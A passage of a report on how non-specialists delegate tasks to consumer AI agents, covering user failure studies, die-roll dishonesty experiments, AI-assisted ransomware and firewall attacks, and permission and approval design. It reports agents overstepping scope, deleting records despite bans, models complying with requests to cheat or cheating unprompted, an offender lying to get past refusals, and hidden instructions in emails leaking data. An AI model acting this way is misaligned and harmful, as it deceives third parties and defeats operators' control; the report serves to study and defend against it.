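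Wiz sells protection against such faults, but a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same one independently. Wiz describes no theft by anyone else, though some may have gone undetected. It also doesn't say whether the AI ever mentioned row-level security to Schlicht, who might have ignored a warning. Human programmers leave databases open too, and although Wiz calls exposed keys a recurring pattern in vibe-coded software, it gives no comparison with software that people wrote themselves. Moltbook is therefore not evidence that AI makes the mistake more often, but it does show that a person can now launch a site for thousands of users without ever coming across the setting that protects them.

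A faulty safeguard can be as hard to spot as a missing one. Wang and colleagues describe an access check written by the agent of Lovable, a tool for building applications with AI. The check worked backwards, admitting unauthorized users and blocking authorized ones. Nothing in the building or publishing process caught the error, and one affected application exposed 18,697 user records.

Experienced users seem to expect serious failures to be hard to notice. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 of them to read short scenarios and rate each failure from 1 to 5 for how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, failures rated as more serious tended to be rated as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). Users rated an agent bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24. These are opinions about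 written scenarios, and in nearly half of the 365 ratings the person had never experienced the failure. People may also judge a failure to be serious partly because it is hard to notice.

### Where the studies' categories agree and differ

The four studies use different names for overlapping problems. The table matches each way of losing sight of a consequence with the closest category in each study, though the matches are approximate.

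| How the consequence disappears | Zhang and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shapira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated limits | Instruction misinterpretation | Unsanctioned scope expansion | Boundary violation | Disproportionate response |
| Permitted steps, unwanted outcome | No close match | Resource inefficiency | Accumulated behavioural drift | Disclosure of sensitive information |
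| Background work | No close match | Unbounded or idle execution | Limited visibility | Waste of resources |
| Errors carried forward | Poor error handling or recovery | Environment adaptation failure | Failure goes undetected | No close match |
| Harm to outsiders | Concerns about societal harms | Exposure of information | No effective repair | Disclosure of sensitive information |
| Missing safeguards | No close match | Security circumvention, in part | Failure goes undetected | Compliance with non-owner instructions |

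All four studies include agents that do more than their operators wanted. They differ much more in how they treat outsiders, mainly because they define failure differently. Mittal and colleagues count departures from what the delegating user expected, so an agent that harmed a stranger while doing what its user expected might not count as a failure. Wang and colleagues include anyone who encounters an agent. Shapira and colleagues looked for security holes, so they tested what strangers could get an agent to do.

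Zhang and colleagues sort failures by the stage of the task, from understanding the instruction to handling errors. Their paper dates from May 2025, and many of the complaints in it are about missed buttons and slow clicking. Several of its more alarming passages describe events that users feared, such as an agent wiping a computer, rather than events they experienced.

Wang and colleagues go further than the others in explaining the pattern. They argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how much an agent does between the points where that person is involved, as well as on the underlying model. Consistent with this, the agent had taken the lead in 54 of the 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but nobody had time to stop it. But the incidents involve different models doing different jobs over a decade, so the collection cannot isolate the effect of the set-up. The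 researchers propose isolating it by keeping the model and the task the same and varying only how the person is involved.

### Why complaints do not give a failure rate

None of these collections can be used to calculate a failure rate, because none includes the number of tasks people delegated. The 4,367 failure posts that Mittal and colleagues' software recognised make up 2.7% of all 163,487 posts, but most posts are not reports on a single task, and people rarely write about uneventful use of an agent. The software also missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. Zhang and colleagues kept only posts about problems, and Shapira and colleagues state that they were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating how often agents fail.

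The collections are biased in both directions. People tend to post about unusual and infuriating failures, which makes agents look worse than they are. But people can't complain about failures they never noticed, so the collections are weakest on the failures this section covers.

Mittal and colleagues checked how well complaints match experience. Before showing the 73 users any scenarios, they asked each one to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. No one mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was also almost unrelated to how many of the users had experienced it (a rank correlation of 0.03). The survey doesn't measure how often failures happen either, because it records only whether a person had ever experienced one.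 Each category also had only 14 to 17 raters.

None of these studies compares specialists with non-specialists. Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users because the questions required experience, and 77% of them worked in software engineering or research. Shapira and colleagues' participants were all AI researchers, and most of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were students or worked in technology. Wang and colleagues did not record how much the people in their incidents knew. Shome and colleagues watched only beginners.

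The closest thing to a comparison is in Mittal and colleagues' survey, where people who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible. Experience might teach people what to look for. The difference might also arise because people who missed a failure would not report having experienced it.

One respondent, whose agent had gone beyond its task, described using a programmers' tool to list every changed line in a set of files, then discarding all the changes with a second command. Non-specialists would probably do worse at catching such a failure, if only because few of them have such a tool for an inbox or a shopping account. None of these studies measured how much worse they would do.

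## How delegation changes what people ask for

Many of the operators described so far did not know what their agents would do. Some people have a reason to prefer not knowing. Suppose a shop's refund form makes customers tick a box stating that their parcel never arrived. If the parcel did arrive, ticking the box is a lie, and many people would not do it. A customer who tells an agent "see if you can get my money back" does not personally make a false statement, even if the agent then ticks the same box.

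Moral distance is the separation between a person and a wrong that someone or something else commits on their behalf. It makes people more willing to request what they would not do themselves, especially when the request can stay vague. The effect predates AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which participants chose another person to decide how much of their money to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give the least, and donations fell. Delegating to machines may strengthen the effect, since a laboratory experiment in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) suggests that decision-makers can shed guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person.

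### The die-roll experiments

The most detailed evidence comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), which reports 13 experiments, mostly with online participants in the United States. In the basic task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a reported 2, and so on up to six cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

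The first study randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Those who delegated instructed the program in one of three ways:

- **Writing rules.** The participant specified which number the program should report for each possible roll. Anyone who wanted to cheat had to spell out the lie, for example by entering a 6 beside a roll of 1.
- **Choosing training examples.** The participant picked one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from. In one set the reports matched the rolls, in another some were too high, and in another they were all sixes.
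- **Setting a goal.** The participant turned a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In the second study, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a program could report the rolls themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever interface they had. The table gives the approximate share of honest participants in each study, with 95% confidence intervals to show the uncertainty of the estimates. The second study's figures for the three interfaces cover only people who chose to delegate.

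| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants | Range, first study | Range, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| By a program following written rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By a program trained on chosen examples | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By a program given a goal | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that honesty would fall when people could get the program to cheat without telling it how. They had not predicted the drop in honesty from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules. Those participants had to spell out every lie, so vagueness cannot explain why more of them cheated. Some people seem to have been willing to cheat simply because something else would submit the false number.

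The dial clearly lowered honesty, but the figure of 15% does not show that the other 85% of people are willing to lie through a machine. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so about 14% of participants would have qualified if everyone had turned it at random. Moving it one notch away from accuracy counted as partial cheating. Participants might also have taken the label "maximize profit" as permission to choose it. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, and the result for the dial held when they reworded its labels.

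### Dishonest requests in everyday language

People instruct Muse or OpenClaw by writing messages, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial setting. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for an AI model and for a human intermediary. Judging by what participants said they had wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, which is close to the share for written rules and far below the share for the dial.

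Independent readers classified 40% of the instructions as dishonest. Most of the difference came from instructions they read as requests for partial cheating, which can be hard to tell from honest ones. Scientific American quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". The hint is clear, but the participant could deny having asked for a lie.

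Andrew Bird's question about moving to the top of the waiting list could also be read in more than one way, though nothing in the published messages suggests that he wanted the agent to break a rule. An outsider who sees only the instruction often can't tell whether it was careless or deliberately worded to be deniable.

In the die-roll task, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that participants requested more cheating from the AI model than from the human intermediary. It would have been reasonable to expect a difference, since Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite research in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a human.

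In a fourth study, which imitated a tax return, people wanted slightly less honesty from an AI model than from a human intermediary. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross as a tax. On average, they wanted a human intermediary to declare 85.0% of their income and an AI model to declare 82.9%. The gap could add up to a large sum across a whole tax system, but it hardly suggests that people stop caring about honesty when they instruct an AI model.

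### Human refusals and machine obedience

The larger difference was in how often the instructions were obeyed. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions. They paid these intermediaries extra for doing what the instruction writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Even so, the human intermediaries obeyed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The AI models obeyed about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

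In the main comparison of models on the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Meta's Llama 3.3 with 79%. The gap between people and machines remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for each, so differences in wording cannot explain it.

A human assistant can be an unintended safeguard. An employee whose boss asks for a few glowing customer reviews may object, or at least ask whether they will come from real customers. Köbis and colleagues cite Rytr, an AI writing tool against which the US Federal Trade Commission issued an order in 2024. The tool had turned vague guidance from users into reviews with specific but false claims. Users did not have to invent the details, and no colleague was there to question them.

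The researchers also tested whether a short warning could make the models refuse. They wrote a general reminder about honesty and harm, a specific reminder that misreporting is dishonest, and a ban on misreporting "under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) or at the end of the participant's message.

In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat under all six arrangements. The three newer models complied with most requests to cheat under five of them, and stopped doing so only when the ban came at the end of the participant's message. In the tax task, the models were more cautious from the start, and any of the three warnings at the end of the message led all of them except Llama to make mostly honest declarations.

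The most effective safeguard, an explicit ban on the specific lie, is also the most awkward to use. Participants who want to cheat will not add the ban themselves. A provider's software can add it automatically, as the researchers' software did, but someone first has to know which lie to prohibit, which is easy when the task is reporting a die roll but close to impossible when an agent can connect to thousands of apps.

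These models are also old. The researchers ran the safeguard test on the die-roll task in January 2025, and newer models differ widely in how readily they cheat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) measured how often seven more recent models cheated when teamed with an agent that stayed silent, behaved honestly or cheated. When that agent stayed silent, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash always did, and the other three cheated in 78% to 83% of cases.

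That experiment measured the agents' own cheating, not their obedience to a dishonest person, so it does not change the compliance rates that Köbis and colleagues reported. It is relevant to vague requests, though, because an operator who only hints at cheating relies on the agent to work out the dishonest method. Some models evidently do that without a hint, so even an innocent request to one of them could lead to cheating.

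### From die rolls to everyday errands

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, argues that the die-roll task and the tax game are good proxies for dishonesty outside the laboratory, even though a false die roll earns only a few cents. Earlier studies have linked behaviour in the die-roll task to fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. Behaviour in the tax game predicts real tax compliance. This supports using the tasks to study who cheats and when, but it doesn't mean that the percentages carry over to shopping or email.

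The real rates could be higher or lower than those in the experiments. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the die, whereas a false insurance claim may be worth hundreds of dollars and carries a risk of prosecution. Lying about the die took money only from the researchers' budget. Participants who wrote instructions first watched short videos of honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest instructions being carried out, so they knew that they could cheat and what would happen if they did. An ordinary operator gets no such demonstration and may never think of cheating, or may find it easier not to think about what the agent will do.

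Köbis and colleagues repeated their main results in their own follow-up studies, so the findings are unlikely to be due to chance. It would be a stronger test if other teams repeated them in other countries and with current agents. Köbis and colleagues note that their tasks left out collusion and other social aspects of delegation, and that moral intuitions vary across cultures.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that it increased cooperation in a game where group members contribute money to avert a shared loss. A person who instructs a program sensibly in that game can gain from the group's success, whereas honesty in the die-roll task only costs money. The effect of delegation on what people ask for therefore probably depends on what they stand to gain, and errands such as refunds and bookings can resemble either game.

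Even if people who use agents are no less honest than before, the number of dishonest acts could grow. Köbis and colleagues point out that easier delegation means more requests of every kind, and that machines carry out more of the dishonest ones than people do. They also note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than speaking to a colleague, which could limit the increase.

Köbis and colleagues aim some of their recommendations at the person giving the instruction. They recommend that people always have the option of doing a task themselves, which 74% of participants in both the third and the fourth studies said they would prefer in future. They also advise against interfaces that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret them. For instance, before submitting a refund claim, an agent could tell the customer that it is about to declare the parcel missing.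 The customer would then see the same false statement as on the shop's own form. Köbis and colleagues did not test such a message, and their results for written rules suggest that some people would approve the lie anyway.

### People who intend harm but lack skill

Some operators need no moral distance because they have already decided to commit a crime, but they lack the ability to carry it out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in the United Kingdom who used Claude to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, and offered it on criminal forums in packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded from the seller's requests that he or she could not have built the encryption or fixed technical faults without the model.

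The same report covers North Koreans who got remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities to earn money for their government. Workers in such schemes used to need years of training. The ones Anthropic observed apparently could not write basic code or professional emails without help, and one asked what a colleague's message about a picnic meant, but their work still satisfied their employers. Another criminal in the report, who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, is a poor example of an unskilled offender because Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated.

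Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported a larger case the following February. Its *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium and found that the attacker had used at least two commercial AI services for planning, writing software and reporting.

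These attacks relied on firewall management pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second sign-in step, rather than on a new flaw in the firewalls. Once inside, the attacker obtained complete sets of login details from several organisations. But the attacker mostly failed against networks with up-to-date software and closed entry points, could not adapt the AI's plans to unexpected conditions, and moved on to easier victims.

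The attacker would not have got in without the weak passwords. The AI's contribution is harder to isolate. Guessing common passwords is an old technique, and much of the attacker's software was freely available. Even so, AWS judges that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, given how much custom software one person or a very small group produced, but nobody can observe what the same attacker would have managed without AI. The AI seems to have increased the scale of the campaign much more than its technical sophistication.

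Anthropic attributes nearly all of the ransomware seller's technical work to Claude. But it reports no sales figures or victims, so it is unclear whether the product ever got past a well-protected organisation's defences. AI providers also see mainly what happens on their own services, and they have reasons to publicise both the power of their models and their success in catching criminals.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) cover many more cases in a newer Anthropic analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the actor behind it, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using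 the model during attacks as well as to prepare for them.

Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. This fits the idea that AI makes up for missing skill, but the selection of accounts may exaggerate the effect. The researchers included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so a beginner who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up would probably not appear. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Their scores measure how concerning a case is, not whether an attack succeeded.

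### Why visibility restrains some operators and not others

Showing careless operators what an action will do tells them something they didn't know. Someone who learns that a booking will remove a stranger from a waiting list can decide against it, and most people presumably would. An operator who hinted at cheating may have already guessed the truth. Telling that person plainly makes the lie harder to deny, which will restrain some people but not others.

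A warning about damage won't deter a ransomware seller who wants to cause it, and better information may even help them choose victims or correct mistakes. The attacker in the firewall campaign kept detailed notes, including plans, stolen passwords and a record of failures. Keeping these notes did not restrain the attacker, but they became useful for defence when Amazon's investigators found them, unencrypted, on a publicly accessible server.

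Stopping malicious operators therefore depends on people and systems outside the operators' control. Providers can train models to refuse, block requests automatically and close accounts. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic now blocks prohibited requests such as ransomware development in real time on its most capable models. Security work that could be used for either attack or defence goes through a verification programme, because people can lie about their intentions. The extortionist in the 2025 report, for example, told Claude that the break-ins were authorised security tests.

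Blocking can work, but offenders may have alternatives. Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had opened, before the group had sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. The group's wider campaign went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers. The firewall attacker used at least two AI services, so a ban from one might only have shifted the work to the other. No provider can cut off a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

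Potential victims can protect themselves whichever model an attacker uses. AWS advises owners of these firewalls to take the management pages off the public internet, replace common passwords and require a second sign-in step. These precautions would have blocked the route into all 600 or so devices, though many small organisations would need a technician to set them up.

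## Permissions and default settings

The owners of those firewalls could have kept the attacker out by changing a few settings beforehand. An agent's operator can also prevent a good deal of harm by setting permissions, which allow or forbid a kind of action or access, before the agent starts work. Permissions suit non-specialists because they work even if no one predicts the agent's plan. For example, an owner who has not let an agent delete files doesn't need to know which command it would have used.

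### What an operator can limit in advance

The most basic way to limit an agent is to choose which accounts it can access. An agent with no access to a bank account can't empty it, even if it misunderstands an instruction. Within an account, many settings separate reading (looking at emails, files or bookings) from writing (making changes, such as sending, editing, deleting or buying). Read-only access is safer, but it still lets the agent see private information. Jarvis, the mailbox assistant in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, leaked bank details because it could both read its owner's emails and write to strangers.

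Spending limits cap a single payment or the total for a day. They are probably the easiest permission for a beginner to set sensibly, since most people know how much money they can afford to lose.

Muse and Dots use separate cloud computers, which protects the operator's own files. But Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that operators can also connect a dot to their own PC and let it control the machine. Doing so gives up much of that protection.

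Software can fill in a stored password without showing it to the model, so a fraudulent website can't trick the model into revealing it. But once the agent has signed in, it can do whatever the account allows, so hiding the password doesn't prevent a mistaken order.

### Software rules and written instructions

A shop owner can tell an agent "never refund more than $50", or can have the payment service reject any refund above $50. The model processes the written instruction along with the rest of its instructions, and may misinterpret or lose it. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction to wait for approval, and Replit's agent deleted records despite a ban written in capital letters. The payment service only compares two numbers, so it rejects a $60 refund regardless of the model's reasoning.

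IBM's *AI agent security best practices guide* describes safety notes in an agent's instructions as "soft guardrails" that do not strictly enforce security. Anthropic makes a similar point in its developer documentation, using the example of a malicious file containing instructions to send customer data to an outside server. Anthropic trains its models to resist such instructions but recommends further protection, such as network controls that can block the request entirely.

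The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes four places where developers can add protection: the model, the guardrails and architecture of the surrounding system, the harness (the software that runs the model and passes on its requests), and the tools. A non-specialist looking at a switch in an app can't easily tell which of these it changes. A switch labelled "Ask me before sending email" may remove the agent's ability to send without approval, or may only add a sentence to the model's instructions.

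Software rules enforce only what somebody thought to write down. A ban on deleting files does not stop an agent from replacing a file's contents with a blank page. A block on `cancelReservation` would have saved the gym member's place, but Andrew Bird only wanted a pilates class and had no reason to think of adding one.

### The controls in Muse

Meta says users choose which apps Muse connects to and whether it can only read email or also send it. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* adds that permissions can be time-limited. Time limits help people who forget what they have connected, because access ends automatically.

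One control is Sentinel, a second agent that runs on the same virtual machine as Muse but is separated from it at the system level. Muse cannot reach the internet without Sentinel's approval, and Sentinel asks the operator when it needs permission. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* calls Sentinel an egress gate, or a checkpoint for outgoing traffic, and says it is unusual in a consumer product.

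A gate like this could have stopped the gym cancellation, which was an outgoing request that changed something on another company's system. But it would have had to judge the request risky. If Sentinel is itself an AI model, as Meta's word "agent" suggests, it can misjudge a risk even though Muse can't bypass it. It might rate a single cancellation as low-risk if it mistook the reservation for the operator's own.

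Meta also says that Muse checks with the operator before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and never sees passwords or card details. Stripe, which supplies the payment system, Link, says that Muse uses the customer's saved payment method at the more than a million businesses that accept Link, and that elsewhere Link issues a single-use card number that works only for the approved purchase.

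These settings restrict the agent, but not necessarily the provider. Meta announced in September that it would later offer a version of Muse encrypted with a key that only the operator holds, so that "not even Meta can access it". The standard version evidently lacks that protection.

### The controls in Dots

A dot comes with built-in rules about when to act and when to ask. Operators can add their own, called Custom Rules. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026), these sort actions into those the dot may perform alone, those that need approval and those it may not perform. Some requirements are fixed. Changing a password or permanently deleting data always requires the operator's consent, according to iDNES.cz's *OpenAI představila Dots. Pomocníka, který vás téměř nebude potřebovat*, a Czech news report.

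Dots also look for useful information without being asked, which OpenAI calls proactive research. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* quotes OpenAI's help page, which says the research tools can read permitted sources and save private notes. They cannot directly send messages, change content through connected apps or control a browser or computer, and Custom Rules cannot lift these restrictions. Software appears to enforce these limits, since a tool with no function for sending messages can't send one even if the model tries to.

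The notes are a possible weak point. If a dot read an email containing a hidden instruction overnight, it might save the instruction in its notes and read it again the next day, when it could act on it. By then the read-only rule would no longer apply, so the operator would depend on OpenAI's usual safety checks, which cover anything a dot does with its research.

OpenAI says that operators review and approve every purchase made through ChatGPT Wallet, which hides the card details from the dot. With approval, a dot can also fill in saved logins. An activity view added in December lists work in progress and what the dot is monitoring.

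Withdrawing a permission does not undo what it allowed. Search Engine Journal notes that disconnecting an app stops new access but doesn't delete what the dot has already saved from it. Operators can't delete individual memories, and Bonifacic reports that they have to delete the whole dot to clear them. Someone who connects a medical inbox by mistake and disconnects it a day later may therefore have to start again with a new dot to remove what the old one saved.

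### How much of this outsiders have checked

Nearly all of these descriptions come from the companies that sell the agents. The table shows who vouches for each control.

| Control | Muse | Dots | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to apps | Chosen app by app; email can be read-only | App permissions and Custom Rules | The provider |
| Limits on actions | Sentinel must approve anything that reaches the internet | Built-in rules; proactive research is read-only | The provider |
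| Purchases | Approval required; card details hidden | Approval required; card details hidden | The provider; for Muse also Stripe, its business partner |
| Passwords | Used without the model seeing them | Used without the model seeing them | The provider |
| Activity | A record of past and planned actions | A view of current, monitored and finished work | The provider |
| Text messages | Not compared here | Only the operator can text the dot | OpenAI, which says outside security firms helped test the connection |

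Only the last row includes outside testing. OpenAI says in its release notes that it and outside security firms did extensive penetration testing (attempts to break into a system) with the company that carries the text messages. It gives no results, and the testing covers one route to the dot rather than its permissions. Stripe's account supports Meta's on payments, but Stripe also benefits from Muse's success.

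Operators can see that a switch exists, but they can hardly test whether it resists an attack. Forkast describes reports from Muse's internal testing as "a much messier story" than Meta's safety claims. This account is second-hand and provides little information about the version on sale, but it is a reason to treat Meta's claims as descriptions of how Muse is meant to work until outsiders publish tests of it, as Shapira and colleagues did for OpenClaw.

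### Why defaults matter more to beginners

A default is the setting that applies until someone changes it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a help page, lists four possible settings for connected apps:

- **Always ask.** ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything.
- **Allow read actions.** It reads freely but asks before making changes.
- **Allow low-risk actions.** It performs low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk ones may need confirmation or be refused.
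- **Allow all actions.** It performs any supported action without asking further.

The third setting applies by default, so people who don't change their settings let OpenAI decide what counts as low-risk. The company lists sending email, deleting files, making purchases and sharing health information as examples of actions that may need additional review. The list is sensible, but it covers general kinds of action, and the software can't identify which calendar invitation would give away a surprise party.

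Changing the default takes several steps. The operator opens the profile menu, then Settings, Plugins and Permissions. On some accounts the menu is called Apps and may lack the general setting, which can also stay hidden until the operator installs a plugin that includes an app. Individual apps and connected accounts may have their own settings. An expert who distrusts the default can do this in a few minutes, but a beginner would first have to know that the default exists and foresee which kind of action might cause trouble. Several of Shome and colleagues' participants misunderstood a button in the middle of the screen, so a menu four levels down is unlikely to help them much.

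Beginners can also loosen a setting without opening the menu. Some approval requests include an "Always allow" button, which lets ChatGPT perform supported actions without asking again. Dots share app permissions with the rest of ChatGPT, so an operator who presses the button to save time during a chat may also loosen the rules for an agent that works overnight. OpenAI reduces this risk somewhat by leaving "Allow all actions" out of the standard account-wide menu, so operators can't normally remove every approval request at once.

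The same company can choose different defaults for similar products. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that organisations build for their staff. By default, these agents always ask before they write to an app. A small business that never changes its settings could therefore get a strict agent or a more permissive one, depending on which product it picked.

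Providers can also change a default later. For large organisations whose administrators did not change the setting, Dots were off in September 2026 and on by 2 December. Unless people opt out, Meta may train its models on their conversations with Muse, including the conversations of people who do not know they can opt out.

The strictest default isn't always the best. An agent that asks before it reads each email saves little work, and an annoyed operator may respond by allowing everything. A good default for beginners would restrict only the actions they can't easily correct, even if some experts found it slow.

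### Five levels of autonomy

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but not how much its user is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats these as separate design choices. In the paper's terms, an agent with few tools has low agency, and an agent that works with little user involvement has high autonomy. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for advice has high agency and low autonomy.

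The paper defines five levels by the user's role. It uses "operator" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a user who directs the work closely. The refund examples below are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and the agent helps on request. An employee handles a refund and has the agent summarise the customer's emails.
2. **Collaborator.** Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time. The agent looks up the order while the employee writes the reply.
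3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences and advice. It proposes a way to settle the complaint, and the employee can request changes but may not be able to take over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent prepares the refund, and the employee allows or refuses it.
5. **Observer.** The agent pays the refund, and the employee watches.

Feng and colleagues argue that a more capable model does not require a higher level of autonomy. A developer can make an agent consult its user before each action even if it could do the whole job alone. If an agent rarely asks, the people who designed it that way are therefore responsible.

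The levels fit individual actions better than whole products. The operator is at most an observer when a dot does background reading, but an approver when it buys things, and Custom Rules can raise or lower the level for other actions. This complicates Feng and colleagues' proposal for an outside body to issue autonomy certificates describing how an agent behaves. A certificate for Dots would have to cover the range of settings an operator can choose, or at least specify the defaults.

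### A shop with three staff

A kitchenware shop run online by an owner and two employees wants an agent to answer customer email and handle refunds, and must first decide whose accounts the agent will use. OpenAI's workspace agents can use the account of whichever employee is running them or a shared account that belongs to the agent. For shared access, OpenAI recommends a service account, which is created for software rather than a person, with access only to what the agent needs. If the owner connected her personal mailbox instead, the agent could also read email from her bank.

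An agent that uses a shared account can give employees powers they do not have themselves. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that agents in Slack, a workplace messaging service, generally use shared connections because Slack cannot pause the work for each person to sign in. An employee with no authority to issue refunds might have one issued by asking the agent, unless the employer restricts who can use it.

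The table shows one possible set of permissions and the worst outcome each still allows, assuming that software enforces all of them.

| Permission | Setting | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read email | The shop's customer mailbox only | The agent believes a false complaint or follows an instruction hidden in one |
| Read orders | Names, addresses and purchases, but no card numbers | Every customer's details leak, if the agent can also send them |
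| Send email | Replies without approval | A damaging or false message reaches a customer |
| Issue refunds | Up to $50 each and 20 a day | $1,000 a day in refunds that nobody was owed |
| Change prices or create discount codes | Forbidden | No loss by this route |
| Delete emails or orders | Forbidden | No loss by this route |
| Use the bank account | Not connected | No loss by this route |

An agent limited to 20 refunds a day of at most $50 each cannot refund more than $1,000 a day. This limit holds whether the agent misreads the returns policy, gets stuck in a loop or falls for a fraud, so the owner doesn't have to know which of these is likely. The agent could split a $200 refund into four payments of $50, but the daily maximum would still be $1,000.

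Both limits are necessary. With only the $50 limit, an agent that issued 500 refunds in a day would cost the shop $25,000. With only the limit of 20 refunds a day, refunds on $400 mixers could cost $8,000. The cap also resets every morning, so an error that nobody notices over a three-day weekend can cost $3,000, and one that lasts 30 days can cost $30,000. A weekly cap of, say, $2,000 would limit the damage from a long-running error.

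A cap also blocks honest refunds. If a faulty batch of $30 kettles brought in 60 legitimate claims in a day, the agent could pay 20, and the staff would have to handle the rest or make the customers wait. The owner can choose the numbers by checking the shop's records for how many refunds it issues on a busy day and how much it could lose and still pay the rent.

The cap does not cover messages. An agent could tell a customer that a glass dish is safe on a gas flame, or accuse someone of fraud over a genuine complaint. It could also promise a customer, in writing, a $300 refund that the payment service then blocks. Limiting the agent to 20 emails a day would reduce the number of such messages, but a single one could still injure someone or ruin the shop's reputation.

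The cap also doesn't limit leaks of customers' details, which depend on a combination of permissions. An attacker who hides an instruction in a complaint can get those details only if the agent reads the complaint, can open other customers' orders and can send out what it finds. Meta's *Practical AI agent security* advises developers to follow the Agents Rule of Two, which limits such combinations so that an attack does less harm if it fools the model.

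The shop could apply the same idea by letting the agent open only the order that a customer is writing about, provided the software checks the sender's address. It could also let the agent draft replies but not send them. The staff would save less time than they hoped, because one of them would have to open and send every reply, but they would have the chance to read each one before it went out.

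## Previews and approval requests

The drafts in the kitchenware shop are previews. A preview shows an action, or its expected effect, before the agent carries it out. In an approval request, the agent pauses and asks the operator to allow or refuse a particular action. Products usually combine the two, but a request can arrive without a useful preview. If OpenClaw had asked Andrew Bird to approve `cancelReservation` followed by a code of 32 letters and digits, he might have worked out what it meant, but most gym members would only have known that their agent was asking for approval.

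### What a preview can show

In *Designing For Agentic AI*, the user-experience researcher Victor Yocco describes an agent that finds out a traveller's flight has been cancelled. Before doing anything, it lists four steps: cancel the old booking, take a seat on a 2:30 pm flight, tell the hotel about the late arrival, and email the new itinerary to the traveller and an assistant. The traveller can accept the plan, edit it or handle the problem without the agent. Yocco wants each step written in plain language, such as "Cancel flight AA123 to San Francisco", rather than as the name of a software command. He would require such a preview for every payment and for any action that is hard to undo or shares information with other people.

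An editable plan is one of several things an agent can show. The table lists five.

| Preview | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editable plan | The steps the agent intends to take, and their order | Steps it adds later, and how it will carry out each one |
| Draft message | The exact words and the recipient | Whether the content is true, and how the recipient will take it |
| Comparison of old and new versions | Every change to a document, calendar or price list | What follows from the change, such as orders at a wrong price |
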